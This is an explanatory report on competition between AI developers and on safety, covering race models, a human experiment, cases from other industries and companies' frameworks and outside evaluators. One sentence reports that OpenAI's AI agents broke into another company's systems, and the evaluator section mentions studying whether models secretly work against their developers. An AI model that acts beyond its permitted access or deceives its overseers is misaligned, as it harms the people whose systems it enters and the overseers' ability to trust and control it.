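In these models, each developer makes one decision. Real AI companies can watch each other for years and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that can do this. (Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races.)

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The *safety threshold* is the most capable AI system that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate, slower than full speed.

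The risk is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the companies share a hazard, which may increase the further the frontier is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever company caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing models remain too capable until safety catches up.

Only the frontier affects the hazard, so a trailing company adds no risk by catching up. But each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, which gives both a reason to hurry.

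Fudenberg and Koh looked for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies that neither company would gain by abandoning. In the racing equilibrium, both always go at full speed. The pacing equilibrium is more complicated:

- A company that is behind always races.
- The leader runs to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The chosen distance can be zero. If safety catches up first, the leader advances with the threshold while its rival closes the gap.
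- Once the companies are level at the threshold, both advance with it. If they are level above it, they pause until it reaches them. If it is too far behind, waiting would cost more than it was worth, and they race.

The hazard determines which equilibria exist. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let g be the speed of the threshold as a share of full speed. Let α be the growth in a company's profits from its own full-speed development, and β the loss from its rival's full-speed development.

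| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance, the same limits apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

As an invented example, suppose a company's full-speed development raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's full-speed development lowers them by 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits are then 10% and 20% a year. Each company's profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both pace. Racing together adds 10 percentage points to each company's growth, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 10% a year.

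The upper limit comes from the case of a company whose rival will race whatever happens. Slowing to the threshold speed means giving up half of its 40% growth, so the company slows only if the hazard is above 20% a year.

At 15%, both equilibria exist. If the companies also discount future profits by 30% a year, pacing is worth five times a company's current yearly profit and racing is worth four times. Both companies would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never stopped. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to deter it from slowing down.

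Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

Although competition makes the companies want to speed up, the threat of a future race can also help them sustain pacing. Both pace, but if either speeds up, they race forever. Where racing is a credible response, this works only if both companies would earn at least as much by pacing as by racing.

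In the pacing equilibrium, the leader can let a racing rival catch up because it expects the rival to pace once they are level. So a close rival doesn't have to make the leader hurry if both companies expect restraint. But if the leader thinks the rival will pass it and keep going, it has much less reason to pause.

The model always has two companies, so it doesn't directly show what a leader would do alone, but dropping the rival from the profit formula gives a rough idea. In the example above, a lone company would gain 20 points of growth by racing instead of pacing, so it would race at any hazard below 20% a year. Two companies could pace once the hazard reached 10%. This suggests that removing a rival wouldn't necessarily slow the leader. But a real company without rivals would probably gain less from a better model because of the replacement effect, which would make pacing more attractive.

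### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its AI system. A company that stops pacing can then race unnoticed for the length of the delay. With a one-year delay and a threshold that moves at half speed, it gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Its rival may start racing too, but can't close the gap if both go at full speed.

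The length of the delay matters only when the effective hazard is between the two limits. Below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the delay is, and at or above the upper limit, it can survive any delay. In the example, pacing survives a delay of up to about three years if the hazard is 15% a year, about 13 months if it is 12%, and about six months if it is 11%. A few months of secrecy can therefore prevent pacing when the companies only slightly prefer it to a race.

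Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research, and give the example of METR, which tests AI models. In this version of the model, a system creates profits and risk only after deployment, so it leaves out any danger from a system that the developer uses only internally.

Their conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ mostly because of timing. Teams that decide only once can use the news that a rival is close only to choose how much risk to take, while companies that can respond to each other can also use openness to check that the other is still holding back. The AI industry is closer to the second case, as long as no single advance ends the race.

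### Three companies in a takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled a race between three AI companies and estimated it in months and probabilities. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, puts another 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

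Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower company knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, which adds risk. In the main version of Gan's model, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so slowing down reduces the total risk.

A catastrophe wipes out what all three companies would have earned. Otherwise, each company keeps a basic value, and one wins a prize worth half the industry's total. A company that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning.

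Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard. Small amounts of it are almost the same as a probability, and 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Discounting alone would require 0.25%. This triples to 0.75% because each company ignores the other two companies' losses in a catastrophe. The remaining 7.5% comes from competition for the prize.

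A rule that sets one research share for all three companies removes both extra terms, because no company gains on another and the rule accounts for everyone's losses. The best rule for the companies would therefore add delay until another month saved only 0.25%.

| Case | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
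| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies, best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Same, but with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule has to be extreme because cutting research delays a company less than one might expect. Gan's formula for the arrival time T, in months, at a research share of x percent, is equivalent to

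2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a research share of 50%, this gives 18 months. At 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. So a company that halves its research share arrives only about four months later. Halving its computing power for research slows the research by only 29%, and its total computing power doubles every six months, so it does its later work with many more chips.

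The delay still lowers the company's chance of winning the prize, from 33% to about 27% if its two rivals keep their research shares at 50%. The same arithmetic limits how much pressure from a rival can speed up development. If a close rival led a company to double its research share from 25% to 50%, the company would finish about four months sooner.

### What one company more or less would change

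The table seems to show that removing one of three companies would lengthen the takeoff from 18 to 27.7 months. Much of this increase depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many companies there are. With two companies, each is therefore responsible for half the hazard rather than a third, and has more reason to slow down.

Gan also considers the case where each company adds a fixed hazard. Two companies then require a 7.5% reduction in hazard for a month's delay, compared with 5.0% in the main version. That is close to the figure for three companies and implies a takeoff of roughly 20 months. Removing a company would then gain about two months instead of almost ten. Under this assumption, adding companies doesn't always make them race harder, but total risk still rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculated,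 which range from one to five.

One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. By the formula above, the two rivals would finish after about 20 months. They don't speed up to take advantage of their competitor's restraint in this case, but for small changes their response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

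Requiring more safety work would help, but the companies would respond by racing harder. If all three had to put 25% of their computing power into safety, they would raise the share they devote to research to 75% by taking computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed. Gan therefore does not expect safety audits alone, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, to slow the race.

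Complete openness would slow AI progress, because no company could get ahead if every company published its capability research immediately. Each would then have the same reason to slow down as under a common rule. This resembles the older innovation models in which instant copying stops progress. Real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish, so they would slow down much less.

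### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and chose κ, the strength of competition for the prize, so that three companies in the model would do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, given Gan's other assumptions, but it can't show that competition is that strong.

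The results depend heavily on other assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing company would accept a month's delay for as little as a 1.7% reduction in hazard. A common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, which removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes companies choose the assumed research share.

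The share of the danger that comes from competition for the prize is also uncertain. Removing that competition before anything else changes closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already take full account of the hazard their own research adds, removing the competition closes only 39% of the gap. With the lower chance of catastrophe, the figures are 69% and 20%.

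The companies in Gan's model also can't respond to each other over time, because each picks one research share for the whole takeoff. A voluntary agreement to go slowly therefore fails, since each company gains by breaking it and faces no later response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, and under some conditions they hold back without any rule. The case for a binding rule is strongest where companies can hide their progress or where a single lead could decide the race.

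Neither model counts the public's losses in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to hold back if they took these losses into account. Gan's common rule is the best one for the companies, but not necessarily for everyone else.

### Testing a race on people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simple race online. Each player represented a company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

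Players earned a few points each round, and always earned more by choosing Unsafe. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The main reward was 100 points, worth £2, for the player who was ahead at the end, and tied players shared it.

The winner could lose all their points from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their points.

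Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance their predictions that people would play Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The researchers later added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time.

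The prize may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds of a game, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the race and has 110.4 points. When the maximum risk is 90%, that player has a 10% chance of losing those points, so the average is about 99. Even a cautious player therefore had a good reason to choose Unsafe at least once.

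The more interesting results came from analyses the researchers had not planned. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In one of the main regressions, this more than doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe. In the researchers' preregistered model, the effect was much smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect was significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another, and it applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results are also associations and don't prove causation, because each choice depends on what happened earlier in the game.

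If the response to a rival's behaviour is real, a careful company just behind the leader might provoke less risk-taking than a careless one at the same distance. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

The risk also differed from the kind that worries people about advanced AI, because a player who chose Unsafe could lose only their own money. The loser of the race faced no risk, so players who expected to lose had a reason to choose Unsafe that a real company might not have. Because no choice could cause a disaster for both players, the experiment didn't test the fear of a shared loss that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

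## Evidence on competition and safety from other industries

In the race models, a company gets ahead by taking more risk. Real companies can also win customers by being safer, and studies of other industries have found both patterns. Competition led English hospitals to save more lives after 2006, but it made New York garages more willing to pass polluting cars in emissions tests. Rivals tend to compete on safety when customers can see it and would suffer without it, and to neglect safety when other people bear the harm or when being first matters most.

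### Biologists who fear being beaten

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams can't see how far their rivals have got. Working longer on a structure improves it but gives someone else more time to publish first.

The field keeps unusually good records. Scientists upload their structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with the date they collected their data. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collection and upload. They measured quality by combining three standard scores for how detailed the data are, how well the structure fits them, and how many of its angles are physically unlikely. They counted a race whenever a second team uploaded a structure of the same protein before the first team's became public.

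Scientists can also fear a rival who doesn't exist, so Hill and Stein looked for projects on which a rival was likely. They predicted how often other researchers would cite each of 20,434 structures, using only facts known in advance, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then ranked the structures by predicted citations and compared those around the 90th percentile with those around the 10th. About 10% of the higher-ranked structures were in a race, compared with about 6% of the lower-ranked ones. Scientists finished the higher-ranked structures two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would put an average structure below about three quarters of the rest.

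The difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. Adjusting for a protein's size, a good guide to its difficulty, reduced the gap by only about 10%. The same scientists also did worse work on their more important projects. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear being second. The quality of their structures fell much less as importance rose. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition cut more than four months from the most important projects and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

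Structures that had actually been in a race were not measurably worse than the rest, which fits less well with the other findings. Hill and Stein think this is because a recorded race is a poor guide to whether the scientists feared one. A survey experiment supports this explanation, since researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

Quality here means how accurate a structure is, and an inaccurate one rarely hurts anyone directly. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also fix a rushed model later, but the model may do harm in the meantime.

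### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. The state fixes the price, but garages can still compete by being lenient, because a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year and may take profitable repair work elsewhere.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Each extra rival raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. The increase is small partly because 93% of cars passed anyway. Bennett and colleagues estimate that one more rival lets through about one in every 100 cars that should fail.

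Several comparisons suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers:

- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- A common trick is to erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test. The rules make this easier with cars built before 2001. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for those cars by 0.25 points each and had almost no effect on newer ones.
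- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition did not make garages more lenient with them.

The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival. A company's only close rival may therefore affect its conduct more than any one of several rivals would, and the theory suggests the same for speed.

Bennett and colleagues describe new garages as leading the race to the bottom, but their figures only partly support this. Each extra rival increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But with no rivals nearby, new garages were almost one percentage point stricter, so by these estimates they were more lenient than established garages only if they had at least five rivals nearby.

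Competition also explains only a small part of the cheating, so removing a rival or two would leave most of it in place. Earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test estimated that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

### English hospitals before and after fixed prices

English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules, with opposite results. In the 1990s, National Health Service hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and could bargain over prices. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found in *Competition and Quality* that hospitals with more competition had shorter waiting times but higher death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits at the expense of survival because buyers could see how long patients waited but had little information about how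 many died.

In 2006, the government introduced a different kind of competition. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, hospitals now received a fixed price for each treatment, and every patient could choose from five hospitals. The government also gave patients information about the quality of care.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) tested how this affected patients. The reform should have affected hospitals in large cities, which have many rivals, much more than hospitals in remote towns, which have few. The study therefore compared how much results changed at the two kinds of hospital. The comparison cancels out any fall in deaths that happened everywhere, for example because of better drugs. The 2010 version used records from 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 patients a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients became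 less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

Deaths after heart attacks were again a main measure. Critics have objected that hospitals don't compete for these patients, because an ambulance usually takes them to the nearest suitable hospital. Competition could still have reduced these deaths if it led managers to run the whole hospital better. City hospitals may also have been improving faster for other reasons, which the comparison can't fully rule out.

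The hospitals after 2006 and the New York garages both had fixed prices and competed to give customers what they wanted. Fixing the price improved safety at the hospitals, where patients want to survive, but not at the garages, where drivers of polluting cars want to pass inspection.

### Car makers on crashes and on exhaust fumes

Car makers compete on crash protection, though they have cheated on another aspect of safety. Few buyers could judge how well a car would protect them in a crash until independent bodies published ratings. When Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, published its first results in February 1997, the Rover 100 got one star out of four, and Rover stopped making it around the end of the year. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo earned them in July 1997.

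Safety ratings mainly improve what they measure. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits something, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016, the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings on that test and crashed them on the passenger's side, which it had not tested before, and only one did equally well.

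Protection for pedestrians also lagged behind protection for people in the car. Euro NCAP at first rated the two separately, and many cars with excellent occupant ratings did badly on pedestrian protection. Buyers have less reason to pay for the safety of someone they might hit than for their own. In 2009, Euro NCAP began including pedestrian protection in a car's overall rating, so manufacturers could no longer ignore it and still get five stars.

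Exhaust fumes harm the public even more than the buyer, and buyers can't easily measure them. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and made the car run more cleanly during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study by Chopra and co-authors that found more of this kind of cheating where competition was fiercer. They measured competition by a manufacturer's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

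The crash ratings are weaker evidence about rivalry, because nobody compared markets with more and fewer manufacturers. They show that companies respond to published ratings when customers can buy from a competitor, and a monopolist would have had less reason to worry about a one-star rating.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

On 1 December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that used much less fuel. Boeing, whose 737 was the best-selling jet airliner in history, had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, announced a large order with Airbus. The airline also agreed to buy a 737 with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, on 30 August.

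Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the regulator approved it in March 2017, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led a flight control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

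The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in September 2020 that competition with the A320neo had put the MAX programme under intense financial pressure. Boeing tried hard to cut costs and keep to its schedule. It also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, which it left out of the pilots' manuals.

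Competition did not make the crashes inevitable. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, missing information for pilots and a badly calibrated part. Commercial pressure was not among them. Airbus was competing just as hard with its own re-engined aircraft, which has had no comparable design failure. The case for blaming competition rests on the House committee's explanation of Boeing's choices.

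Competition from Airbus clearly changed what Boeing built and when. Boeing updated the 737, a 1960s design, and so gave airlines a more efficient aircraft years before it could have delivered a new one. Under similar pressure, a leading AI developer might add capabilities to an existing system when a slower redesign would be easier to make safe.

### When rivals compete on safety

The cases differ in four main ways that might explain their results.

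| Case | Could buyers see safety or quality? | Who bore most of the harm? | What did rivals compete on? | Safety or quality under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, through public scores | Later researchers | Being first | Worse |
| Emissions tests | Few wanted it | The public | Leniency | Worse |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Patients | Price and waiting times | Worse |
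| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Quality | Better |
| Crash protection | Yes, through ratings | People in the car | Price, features and ratings | Better where rated |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Passengers and crew | Fuel use, delivery date and training costs | Worse, according to the House committee |

A customer can soon tell whether an AI model writes good code, but not whether it would help someone build a weapon. Askell and colleagues compare this to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge either. Waiting for accidents to reveal which products are dangerous is a bad approach when an accident could be catastrophic.

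Outside ratings could help, as they did for cars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces an index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In summer 2025, Anthropic got a D for its plans to control extremely capable AI, Google DeepMind got a D minus and the other companies got an F. Those grades gave a worried customer little reason to choose one company over another, although some of the first crash ratings were also very bad. A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed test for whether a company could control a system it hasn't built yet, whereas testers can crash a car and measure the damage. Companies might also improve only what the index measures, as carmakers did with the SUVs that were strong on one side.

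Competition gives an AI company good reason to protect its customers' data, but less reason to prevent harm to other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Biased results hurt the defendant, not the court that bought the software.

A shared hazard is harder to classify, because a disaster that harms everyone also harms the developer's customers. But one customer's choice of model hardly changes the chance of such a disaster, so even a very worried customer may choose the better or cheaper model, just as a driver who dislikes smog may still want their own car to pass an emissions test.

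**The effect of competition on safety may depend on whether rivals compete mainly on price or speed.** The biologists had public quality scores and still rushed, because being first brought more credit than being accurate. Making safety visible may therefore not stop AI companies from rushing if the first to launch wins most of the customers or investment. AI companies also compete on price, as the hospitals did in the 1990s, which could push them to cut safety work that customers don't notice. But fixing AI prices, as the government did for the hospitals, would improve safety only if customers wanted safer models and could recognise them.

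Liability and licensing can both give a company a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, but neither is reliable. New York inspected its garages regularly and took away 66 licences in 2010, yet competition still made garages more lenient. Boeing needed the regulator's approval for the MAX, but Boeing employees did some of the checking on the regulator's behalf. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

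American AI developers can release a model without the kind of certification an aircraft needs, so they face even less of a check before launch than aircraft makers do. Liability may do little to make up for this when the possible damage is very large. If an accident could cost $500 billion, a company with $50 billion can lose at most a tenth of that, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability also deters a company only from risks it recognises. In early 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the MAX to cost it more than $18 billion, far more than a second sensor would have.

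## How rivalry has affected AI developers' safety practices

AI developers have copied some of each other's safety practices, but they have also cited each other's behaviour as a reason to promise less. Several companies published safety policies after Anthropic did, and in 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators into the company. However, OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time in 2025, and both companies have made some commitments conditional on what competitors do.

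### The spread of safety frameworks

A *safety framework* sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what protection it will add if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework from a major developer, and Anthropic has said that this way of managing risk should be "exportable".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy |
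| Autumn 2023 | The British government asks leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise governments that they will publish frameworks by February 2025 |
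| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
| September 2025 | California passes a law that makes large developers publish frameworks from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts a similar law |

OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's and had the same basic design, in which higher levels of danger trigger stronger protection. Even *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which is very critical of Anthropic, credits the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks. It also traces the California and New York laws to the same idea.

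But governments were asking for similar policies almost from the start. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped Anthropic with its policy and was encouraging other developers to write one. OpenAI may have responded to Anthropic, the British government, METR or all three. The Seoul deadline better explains why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks, because they did so in the month of the deadline, nearly a year and a half after Anthropic. Now that California requires frameworks, having one is no longer evidence that a company is following a competitor's example.

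Protection against biological weapons is a more demanding test, because it costs money and annoys some customers. In April 2025, OpenAI added a filter for dangerous biology questions to its o3 model. Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Two months later, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and gave it safeguards similar to Anthropic's. No law required either company to do this. OpenAI wasn't simply copying Anthropic, because its o3 filter came first. The two companies seem to have reached the same point at about the same time, under frameworks each had written earlier.

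### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The clearest case of one developer matching another came on 12 September 2026. Amodei promised in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the work itself. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

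The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings.

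OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
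| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff take part |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
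| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and receives a reward when it succeeds.)

OpenAI has therefore begun to let evaluators in, but not on the terms Altman promised. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee would have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. Many safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) the same. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final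 say on much of what the evaluators can investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

The terms give the evaluators some independence. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

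Rivalry may not have produced these programmes, even though the timing of the two promises suggests it did. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argues that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that OpenAI linked the programme to an accord it had signed at the White House on 29 September. California also sued OpenAI over its safety record around the time of the announcement. The accord can't explain Altman's original promise, which came 17 days earlier, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny that summer because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

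Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI's decision to make the promise more than how OpenAI kept it. It may still have some effect, because critics can now compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. Anthropic also needed some pushing. Days before Anthropic announced the METR agreement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

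### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

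The dates fit the argument that a long lead gives a company time to be careful. No other company had released a comparable model when OpenAI was testing GPT-4, but when it was testing o3, Google had just taken first place on Epoch AI's index with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also hurried. It released that model as an experimental version in March 2025 and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later.

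But OpenAI was not always careful, even when it had a long lead. While it was testing GPT-4, it rushed out ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI could have learned from GPT-4 how to test o3 faster. Comparing the tests OpenAI ran on each model would be more informative than comparing the number of days. If o3 received every test that GPT-4 did, and the testers had enough time to follow up surprising results, shorter testing might have done little harm. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if testers had to drop some of the work.

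### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

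These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its competitor's level, but they would allow it to come close. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's blocks 60%. If criminals can already get what they want from the competitor, OpenAI might decide that blocking only 70% adds little danger. A third company with the same rule could then compare itself with the other two and weaken its own filter. OpenAI must announce any change, so the public should at least know if it uses the clause.

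Anthropic had put a similar exception in its policy in October 2024. Under that exception, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's example spread an exception as well as a safeguard. Or the two companies may have independently seen the same problem with promising to be careful while a competitor isn't.

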